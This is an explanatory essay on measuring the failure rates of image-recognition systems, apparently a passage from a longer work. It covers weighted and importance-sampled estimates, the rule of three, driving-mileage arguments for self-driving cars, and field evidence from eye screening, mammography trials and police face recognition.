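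CLIP scored 38.3% on the generated animals. The researchers had searched for descriptions, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day, whose pictures fooled a classifier more than 84% of the time. The score therefore mainly shows that CLIP shares many of that classifier's weaknesses.

### Comparing the same image before and after

All the drops so far are differences between two averages, and an average can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Saxena and colleagues counted these changes. At the strongest settings on MMMU-Pro, 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 1.7 points even though 7.3% of answers switched between right and wrong. Some of the improvements were probably lucky guesses, since damage is unlikely to make a picture clearer.

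Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort each pair of answers into five groups. The model may be right both times, go from right to wrong, go from wrong to right, repeat the same wrong answer or give two different wrong answers. The drop in accuracy depends only on the second and third groups:

drop in accuracy = share that became wrong − share that became right

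Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 images right before a change and 890 right after it. At least 790 images must have been right both times, because 900 + 890 − 1,000 = 790, and at most 890 were, so between 10 and 110 images became wrong. The change is nearly harmless if that number is 10, but if it is 110, the change had a large effect that improvements on 100 other images concealed. Finding the actual number requires comparing the results for each image before and after the change.

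Pairs also show changes in confidence. If a system still labels an image correctly but its confidence falls from 95% to 70%, a threshold of 80% will now send the image to a person, so the rejection rate rises even though accuracy hasn't changed. Total rejections and accepted errors can be counted without pairs, but pairs show which images were affected, which helps to find the cause.

Artificial damage can also help testers decide which images to photograph again. Wei and colleagues took images that a model got right and applied nine kinds of damage at two strengths. They ranked the images by the average probability that the model still gave to the right label, and compared the ranking with the model's failures on photographs of the same images on screens and in print. Under fairly mild conditions, the fifth of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45%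 of those on prints, compared with about 20% for a random fifth. When images were ranked by the model's confidence in the undamaged versions, the riskiest fifth contained 58% and 36%.

Taori and colleagues' weak correlations concern a different question from Wei and colleagues' findings, although the two seem to conflict. Taori and colleagues compared models, asking whether one that resists artificial damage will also resist a natural shift, while Wei and colleagues compared images for a given model. If a model only just recognises an image, almost any change to the image may make it fail, whether or not the model is robust overall.

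### Choosing shifts that match a use

A city that wants to use roadside cameras to sort passing vehicles into cars, vans, buses and lorries should begin by listing how the real photographs will differ from the test photographs. The differences might include new cameras, darkness, rain, dirty lenses and any resizing the software does before the image reaches the model. The list can leave out upside-down vehicles, however badly the model does on them.

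To test the effect of new cameras, the city should keep all the images from several cameras out of training. Ten thousand photographs from one of these cameras would give a precise estimate of accuracy at that camera, but would not show how much accuracy varies between cameras. If accuracy at five of them is 98%, 97%, 98%, 81% and 97%, the average of 94.2% doesn't represent any of them, and someone should inspect the fourth camera.

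People hardly notice resizing, yet enlargement did the most harm in Saxena and colleagues' tests. The city can check the effect of resizing by running the same photographs through the real software and through a version that doesn't resize them, then comparing the two answers for each photograph.

Fog may be too rare for the city to collect many photographs of it before the system starts work. The city could then add artificial fog to its own photographs, provided that it also tests the model on the few real foggy ones it has. If the model loses much more accuracy in real fog than in artificial fog, the artificial fog is a poor substitute. A person should also look through the altered photographs, because the model shouldn't be marked wrong where the fog is too thick for anyone to tell a van from a lorry.

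The city should keep the results for each condition and camera separate, because fog may affect a camera on a bridge every autumn morning but will never affect one in a tunnel.

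## Estimating a failure rate from a test with many hard cases

Separate results show the city which cameras need attention, but not whether the whole system will misclassify fewer than, say, one vehicle in 200. That requires combining the results into a single failure rate. A test with many hard cases can give a fair estimate of that rate if it also includes ordinary images and the tester knows how often each kind of image occurs in use.

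### Weighting each group by its share of use

Suppose people use an app to name the objects in their pictures. Of these pictures, 90% are ordinary photographs, 9% are photographs that people find difficult, and 1% are drawings and other stylised images. The developer tests the app on a random sample from each group, deliberately making difficult and stylised pictures a much larger share of the test than they are of actual use.

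The app makes 67 errors on 2,000 pictures, a raw error rate of 3.35%. That would be its failure rate if half the pictures in use were ordinary, a quarter difficult and a quarter stylised, as in the test. To find the rate in actual use, imagine 10,000 pictures from users. About 9,000 are ordinary, and the app gets 0.2% of those wrong, or 18. It also gets 27 of the 900 difficult pictures and 10 of the 100 stylised ones wrong. The total is 55 errors in 10,000, or 0.55%. In general,

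failure rate = Σ w_g × (k_g / n_g)

where w_g is the share of use that falls in group g, n_g is the number of images tested from that group, and k_g is the number of errors on them.

| | Share of use | Images tested | Errors | Error rate | Added to the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.18 points |
| Difficult | 9% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 0.27 points |
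| Stylised | 1% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.10 points |

Stylised pictures account for three-quarters of the errors in the test but less than a fifth of those in use.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. If e_g is a group's error rate, the variance of its estimate is e_g(1 − e_g) / n_g. Multiplying the rate by w_g multiplies the variance by w_g², and the variances of separate samples add up, so

standard error = √( Σ w_g² × e_g(1 − e_g) / n_g )

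For the app, the standard error is about 0.15 points. The app almost never fails on ordinary pictures, but they contribute 77% of the variance because their weight is so large. Another 1,000 ordinary pictures would reduce the standard error to about 0.11 points, while another 1,000 stylised ones would make almost no difference.

Even 0.15 points is a little optimistic, because the uncertainty is greater above the estimate than below it. Two errors in 1,000 ordinary pictures are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.02% to 0.72% on such pictures. At 0.72%, the app's overall failure rate would be about 1.0%.

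A random sample of 2,000 pictures from users would have had a standard error of about 0.16 points, so the extra hard cases made the estimate slightly more precise. But too many of them can make it worse. If the test had 20 ordinary pictures and 1,980 others, the app would probably make no errors on the ordinary ones, and the estimate would then miss a third of the failures that occur in use.

### Importance sampling

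The same correction works for single images. Let p(x) be the probability that a picture from a user is picture x, and q(x) the probability that a picture in the test is x. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in use is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all possible pictures. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

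The last expression is an average over pictures drawn for the test, so a tester who draws n of them can estimate it with

estimate = (1 / n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

This is importance sampling, which counts a failure as more than one if the test contains too few pictures of its kind, and as less than one if it contains too many. In the app's test, a failure on an ordinary picture counts as 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, one on a difficult picture as 0.36, and one on a stylised picture as 0.04. The 67 failures therefore count as 3.6 + 5.4 + 2.0 = 11, and 11 / 2,000 is again 0.55%.

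The method works only if every picture that users might supply and that the system would get wrong has some chance of appearing in the test. Owen (2018) writes this condition in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, as q(x) > 0 wherever f(x)p(x) is not zero. If such a picture has no chance of appearing, its term is missing from the sum, and weighting cannot restore it.

A test of hard cases alone does not meet this condition unless the system never fails on ordinary images. If the developer had tested only the difficult and stylised pictures, the formula would have given 0.37%, leaving out the 0.18 percentage points from ordinary ones. Testing more hard pictures would not correct this. The same lack of results on ordinary images is why the overall error could earlier be placed only between 0.1% and 99.1%.

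Sometimes a tester knows the weights only up to a constant factor, and so divides by their total instead of by n. Owen points out that the test must then cover everything that occurs in use, including images on which the system never fails. If the test included only the hard pictures, this method would give 3.7%, which is the app's error rate on hard pictures rather than its failure rate in use.

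Filtered test sets such as ImageNet-A also break the condition, because a network can fail on photographs that the filter removed. People picked the final photographs by hand, so nobody knows the probability q(x) that a given photograph entered the set.

Testers usually weight groups of pictures because, in practice, nobody can calculate p(x) for a single photograph. This works if the tested pictures in each group are typical of that group in use. If the developer had picked the 500 strangest drawings available, the 10% error rate on them would not apply to the drawings users upload.

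Very large weights are another danger. Owen considers a software project that has ten tasks of random length and normally takes about 18 days, and estimates how often it would take more than 70. A first attempt made every task four times as long on average, so that more simulated projects would overrun, and then used weights to correct for the change. One of the 10,000 simulated projects received 43% of the total weight, and the whole set gave about as much information as five equally weighted projects. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date worked far better.

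A simple safeguard is to draw some of the test pictures directly from those the system receives in use. If a tenth of the draws come from use, q(x) is at least a tenth of p(x) for every picture, so the weight p(x)/q(x) given to any failure is at most ten. Kinds of failure that nobody has thought of also have some chance of appearing in the test.

### Use profiles and uncertain weights

In software engineering, an operational profile describes how often each kind of input will occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply the idea to image classifiers and similar systems. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the classifier's reliability in each cell, and weight the cells by the operational profile. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. They demonstrated a prototype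 on simplified cases.

Small cells make it more plausible that the images in each cell are equally difficult for the system, but they leave fewer test images per cell and require more weights. Zhao and colleagues have to estimate the profile as well as the error rates.

This is the most serious objection to weighted estimates, since wrong weights give a wrong answer even if every group's error rate is exact. These are the app's failure rates under different profiles, with its error rates unchanged:

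| Ordinary | Difficult | Stylised | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.32% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.55% |
| 89% | 9% | 2% | 0.65% |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.11% |

The failure rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point of use that shifts from ordinary to stylised pictures. The effect depends on how much the error rates differ between groups. If all three groups had the same error rate, the mix of pictures wouldn't change the overall failure rate.

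If the app is already in use, the developer can estimate the weights by sorting a random sample of users' pictures into the three groups. Uncertainty about the weights raises the standard error from 0.145 to only 0.150 points with a sample of 1,000 pictures, but to about 0.19 with 100. Sorting takes less work than testing because nobody has to check the app's answers.

A harder problem is that use may change after the sample is taken. If a greeting-card company recommends the app and stylised pictures replace ordinary ones until they make up 10% of use, the failure rate will rise to 1.4% even though the app hasn't changed. Before release, there may be no users to sample. The developer should then calculate the failure rate for several plausible profiles of use and publish each group's error rate, so that buyers can apply their own weights. Someone who knows nothing about the weights can say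 only that the failure rate is no higher than the worst group's, here about 10%.

A use profile also helps developers decide what to fix. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who search for failures without considering the profile may use their limited resources on inputs that users rarely supply. Halving the app's errors on difficult photographs would lower its failure rate by 0.135 points, compared with 0.05 points for stylised pictures, even though the test found more than three times as many errors on stylised pictures.

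### The rule of three

Developers sometimes test a system on images drawn at random from use and find no failures. This limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

If the true failure rate is F, the chance of n independent images without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below F, that chance has to be at most 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

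The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 images without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 images in total, provided that they planned for that possibility in advance and didn't keep testing until the result looked good.

A system needs a true failure rate much lower than the limit to have a good chance of passing. At 0.05%, half the limit, it would process 3,000 images without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

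The images also have to be sampled independently from all those the system will see in use. Three thousand frames from one video may all show the same kettle, so they are not independent. A test on 3,000 hard images can only put a bound on the failure rate for hard images.

A random sample can include too few stylised pictures to estimate the error rate on them precisely. Three thousand of the app's pictures would include only about 30 stylised ones, and getting all 30 right would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5% on that group. A developer who has promised a separate error limit for stylised pictures will need to test many more of them.

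### Proving a self-driving car safe by driving it

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, the subject of the most detailed work on estimating rare failures of systems that rely on recognition. A crash rate measures the whole vehicle, including its planning and brakes, so it doesn't show how often its recognition system mislabels something.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

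That is the easiest case. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its true value, a tester needs about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. By the same formula, a tester would need about 17,500 random pictures to estimate the app's 0.55% failure rate that precisely. If the cars' death rate were actually 20% lower than the human rate, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Less severe failures are much easier to measure because they are more common. For example, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash of any kind would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate for such crashes.

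Kalra and Paddock note that these figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known. People don't report all crashes, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) added that the miles count only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. A million miles on dry motorways can't establish a crash rate for city streets in the rain.

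Another objection is that engineers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post by a researcher who had co-written a reply to Kalra and Paddock, argues that the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose a recognition system fails on either one image in 10,000 or one in 500. After 1,000 images without a failure, someone who was 90% sure of the lower rate will be 98% sure, while someone who was 50% sure will be 87% sure. According to the post, strong safety claims are still hard to prove this way because the result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which also needs evidence.

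### Concentrating on dangerous traffic

Importance sampling can reduce the number of miles a test needs. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built a simulator in which other vehicles mostly drive as they do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test, with a probability learned by a neural network. For each move, the simulator divides its probability in ordinary traffic by its probability in the test. Any crash is then weighted by the product of these ratios over the whole run.

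In one experiment, each run covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The car crashed in 0.32% of the dangerous runs, compared with about one in six million runs in ordinary traffic. Without weights, the first figure would overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. With weights, the results agreed with those from ordinary traffic to within the precision of the experiment, including for different types of crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

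They then tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated vehicles around it. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million runs on each.

The simulator produces many crashes but still meets the condition for a fair estimate, because most moments follow normal traffic and it only makes the dangerous moves more frequent. The researchers also found that the number of crashes alone is a poor measure of a test's quality. One training method steadily raised the raw crash rate but produced a test that underestimated the real crash rate.

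This saving is far greater than in the app's test, where many hard cases improved precision only slightly. A car with no other vehicle nearby can't hit one, so the researchers could identify in advance the few moments that matter. Images often provide no such guide. A network may call a kettle a teapot even in a clear photograph, and a third of the app's failures in use are on ordinary pictures. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022), a study of autonomous vehicles whose listed topics include traffic-sign classifiers, reports a smaller but still large saving. Its importance-sampling method needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing for an estimate within 10%.

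Feng and colleagues' estimate covers only crashes that arise from the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, though they mention that a later version could add weather. Without weather, a crash that happens because fog hides a lorry cannot appear in the test, so the weighted rate leaves it out. The weights also depend on how well the recorded data describe ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a later study of the same approach, also defines the crash rate as an average over ordinary driving, so any error in the model of ordinary driving carries over to the estimated rate.

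### Scenario sets and road records in 2026

Developers now combine mileage with sets of difficult scenarios. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes this as testing in representative and dangerous situations rather than relying on total mileage alone. Because dangerous situations are rare and expensive to record, much of the research is about generating them. A car that fails one of these scenarios has a fault worth fixing. But to estimate a crash rate from the car's pass rate, testers also need to know how often each scenario occurs and to account for the ordinary driving in between.

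Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. On its safety page, Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software can avoid crashes that people didn't. But the set contains only situations in which people failed, so testing on it can't show whether the software fails in situations that people handle easily. ImageNet-A has the same limitation, except that its images were selected using the failures of a surrogate model instead of human drivers.

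By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. At the 2013 human rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record without a death would be only about enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low to detect a significant difference.

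The evidence is much stronger for less rare outcomes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this difference, even though three is a small number. If the human figure is right, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. There were also 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

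These comparisons depend on weights too. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, and 1.95 in the parts of Phoenix where it drives. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but would be only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't weight by time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get little snow, so it is not evidence about driving on freeways or in snowy winters.

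The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, made its own count in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 64 crashes serious enough that a typical driver would report them to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than people's, close to the company's own figure.

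Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively little. The overall reduction of 68% is therefore weak evidence of how Waymo would perform in a new city. *Rise of the machines*, which reported these figures, limits its conclusions to the vehicles it examined.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had ten crashes of this severity, which would be an excellent record over 100 million miles but a terrible one over 100,000.

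## Checking the estimate in real use

Insurers can count Waymo's crashes because crashes leave a record, but many recognition errors don't. A tumour that a system misses may go unnoticed for a year or two, and nobody may ever find out that a system failed to recognise a wanted person in a crowd.

Patrick Grother, who compared the two groups of census digits at NIST, later worked on its face-recognition tests. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson describe three ways to test such systems. A technology test runs software on stored images. It is cheap and repeatable, but it doesn't measure camera failures or how people use the results. A scenario test has a few hundred volunteers use the system in a simulated setting. An operational test measures the system in actual use, but the tester often doesn't know the right answers, such as which travellers at a border gate are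 impostors.

Medical imaging and face recognition both have enough evidence of each kind to compare early tests with later use.

### Spectrum bias

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a study can misrepresent a diagnostic test by including too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The distortion caused by an unrepresentative mix of patients is called spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses the term "spectrum effect" instead, because a test's performance really does vary between groups of patients, and the mistake is to apply one group's figure to another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes MRI scans for ruptured breast implants that appeared 14 times as accurate, on a scale based on odds, in patients with symptoms as in patients without.

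Disease is rare among the people radiologists screen. If six women in 1,000 have breast cancer, researchers need about 17,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers. They often run an enriched reader study instead, in which radiologists and the AI read a small set of scans with a much higher rate of disease than a clinic would see.

Suppose an AI flags 90% of obvious cancers, 50% of subtle ones, 20% of healthy breasts with a harmless lump and 2% of other healthy breasts. The same AI then meets two sets of women:

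| | Reader study | Consecutive patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious cancers | 80 | 30 |
| Subtle cancers | 20 | 30 |
| Healthy, with a harmless lump | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy, no lump | 50 | 9,440 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers flagged) | 82% | 70% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 89% | 97% |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 88% | 13% |

Sensitivity is lower among the consecutive patients because more of their cancers are subtle, and specificity is higher because fewer of the healthy women have lumps. So an enriched study can overstate a system's sensitivity and understate its specificity. The last row changes most, mainly because cancer is much rarer among consecutive patients.

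### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, and that a patient could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read a retinal photograph. Google had a system that read such photographs with over 90% accuracy. Its researchers had also tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

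For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses often had to take the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs, although they were ordinary for those clinics. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist even if nothing was wrong.

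If a system refuses 20% of images and grades 95% of the rest correctly, only 76% of all images get a correct answer. The earlier test couldn't measure the effect of refusals because it included no ungradable images. Blaming the nurses for most of the refusals would be unfair, since the quality limit suited better conditions than many clinics had.

The test on clear images predicted accuracy well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image. The system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. It caught 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and had almost the same specificity. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight. A health ministry planning appointments would need the referral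 rate as much as the accuracy.

### Breast screening

The best evidence on mammography comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women had screening with AI and 52,872 had the usual double reading. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

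A trial like this needs a way to find cancers that everyone missed. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

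That is about 82 women compared with 93. The difference could easily be chance, since these numbers are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

The evidence that screening found more cancers is stronger. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For the whole trial, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

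sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, where 6.4 is the rate of cancers found at screening and 1.55 is the rate of interval cancers. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, gives a sensitivity of 73.8% without AI and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the rate without AI. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. The European panel thinks most of them were worth finding, since they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. I find that plausible, but results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

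#### Which earlier tests predicted this

*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI in breast imaging, describes an enriched reader study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. The study correctly indicated that AI would help radiologists find more cancers. But without AI, its radiologists wrongly suspected cancer in 23% of healthy women, compared with 1.5% in the Swedish trial's control group. AI can't explain the difference, because neither group used it. The selection of scans probably explains much of it, and radiologists may also be quicker to suspect cancer when they expect many cases.

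Reader studies also overstated how well AI working alone compares with radiologists. *ESR Essentials* compares the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random scan with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a random healthy one. In reader studies of ordinary mammograms, the AUC was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' past readings of consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally well. The tests on consecutive patients were therefore a better guide to what AI could do alone. Neither kind of test predicted the 44% reduction in work, which depended on how the Swedish clinics divided the reading.

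#### Whose error it was

The trial measured the AI and the radiologists together. An interval cancer may mean that the AI gave a low score and the radiologist also missed the tumour, or that the AI marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark. There may also have been no visible sign of cancer on the scan. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the screening scans of 119 women in Switzerland who later had interval cancers. Radiologists saw signs of cancer in the scans of 37 women and none in those of the other 82. Some of the 37 may not have been errors, because a tumour is easier to see once you know that one appeared.

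Errors are easier to attribute to the radiologists or the AI if the radiologists decide before they see the AI's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this design in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists and the AI read each scan independently, and any scan the AI scored above a fixed limit went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This records what each reader noticed but doesn't save the radiologists any initial reading.

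### Faces in portraits and on video

A face-recognition system scores how similar a new face is to each face in a stored gallery and reports a match if the best score passes a threshold. It can miss somebody who is in the gallery or match somebody who isn't.

The best systems now make very few errors on controlled portraits. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that one system found the right person in a gallery of 12 million police photographs 99.88% of the time. Grother and colleagues report that one company's software missed 31% of people in 2018 but under 0.3% in 2023. Both figures are for a gallery of 1.6 million, with false alarms in 1% of searches.

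NIST's tests on video give a wider range of results. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compare the lowest share of people missed by any system in 2015 and 2024:

| Scene | 2015 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boarding gate | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 62% | 20% |

People in video journalism are hard to recognise partly because the celebrities often face away from the camera, and their gallery pictures were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. In a separate test with long lenses, systems could recognise people at 300 metres but did much worse at 650 metres.

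A buyer should expect somewhat worse results than these. The table shows the best result for each scene among 31 programs from eleven developers, and the best program may differ from scene to scene. The boarding-gate test used only 250 people, so by the rule of three, a system that missed none of them could still miss about 1% of travellers. The number of false matches allowed also varies by row, from one at the gate to 200 in the arena, so the table is better for tracking progress within a scene than for comparing scenes.

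Grother and colleagues say a portrait search will always succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is good enough. Even then, they warn about twins and deliberate attacks. A street camera can't guarantee most of these conditions.

### A police field test

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested how well the claim holds on a street. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times, among ordinary crowds. The laboratory later ran the recorded video through NeoFace, the police's software at the time, with a watchlist of about 178,000 faces.

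| Threshold | Volunteers found | False matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.60, accepting poorer views of faces | 89% | 0.30% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |

The third row gives the main result, for the software's default threshold. The system missed the volunteers on 11% of their walks. Mansfield estimates that a more typical watchlist of 10,000 faces would produce one false match per 6,000 people. That would be about six false alerts on the busiest day, when about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras. If ten of them had been wanted, the system would have found about nine, and two in five of its alerts would have been false.

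In about 4,000 searches using still photographs of the same people, including selfies, the same software always ranked the right person first. These searches had no threshold, which makes success easier, but a threshold of 0.653 would have missed the right person in only 13 of them, or about 0.3%. On video, a slightly lower threshold of 0.64 missed 21%, so the lack of a threshold explains little of the difference. NIST's portrait tests therefore predicted the results on stills but not those on the street, where people block each other from view. On the most crowded day, the system found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres and 77% of shorter ones.

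Even 89% may be optimistic for police work. The testers relaxed the London settings after seeing results on the same videos, which raised the figure from 85%. The volunteers had agreed not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old. Grother and colleagues show that systems miss more people as photographs age, especially people photographed as teenagers. But compressing the saved video may have lowered the score.

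The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at 0.60. *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* reports an academic's objection that the study doesn't support a claim of bias-free use. The objection is fair. Only seven people had false matches at the relaxed settings, and none was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks. If every group had the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 1.5% (0.55⁷). This comparison was made after seeing the data, so it doesn't prove bias, but it is a poor basis for ruling it out. At 0.56, where there were more false matches, Black volunteers had significantly more than others.

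#### What happened in police use

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, London's Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among 3.1 million images in one annual report. A rate of one in 6,000 would have produced more than 500. This doesn't necessarily contradict the field test, because a stricter threshold would explain the difference. At a threshold of 0.64, the test produced no false matches. That result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 130 false matches in 3.1 million images with a watchlist of 10,000. Smaller watchlists, or several images of the same person, could also lower the rate.

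But the police count doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses, and only a test with volunteers can measure that increase.

The report separates the system's errors from the officers'. The system produced ten false alerts. Officers rejected four of them, and in the other six cases they spoke to the person for under five minutes before letting them go.

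Mistakes with still images can be much worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The software made the false match, but the police could have checked it against the video. Mansfield's perfect score on stills doesn't show that a system would avoid such mistakes, because everyone in that test was in the database. A search without a threshold returns the closest faces even when the right person isn't in the database.

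### What to log

An organisation that uses a recognition system should keep a record of:

- every image the system receives, including those it refuses, with the camera, software version and threshold
- the system's answer and its confidence
- what the user decided, and whether they had already seen the system's answer
- the right answer, if anybody finds out, and how they found out

Checking only the alerts reveals false alarms but not misses. To find misses, somebody has to examine a random sample of the images that produced no alert, follow people up as the Swedish trial did, or occasionally send volunteers past the cameras.

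### When to re-test

Any change to the software, even an upgrade, calls for a new test. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of the mammography software, which was used in the Swedish trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. So the upgrade improved results on cancers that screening was already finding, but not on those it had missed. A clinic that sends top-scoring scans to two radiologists would also need to check whether the upgrade changes their workload.

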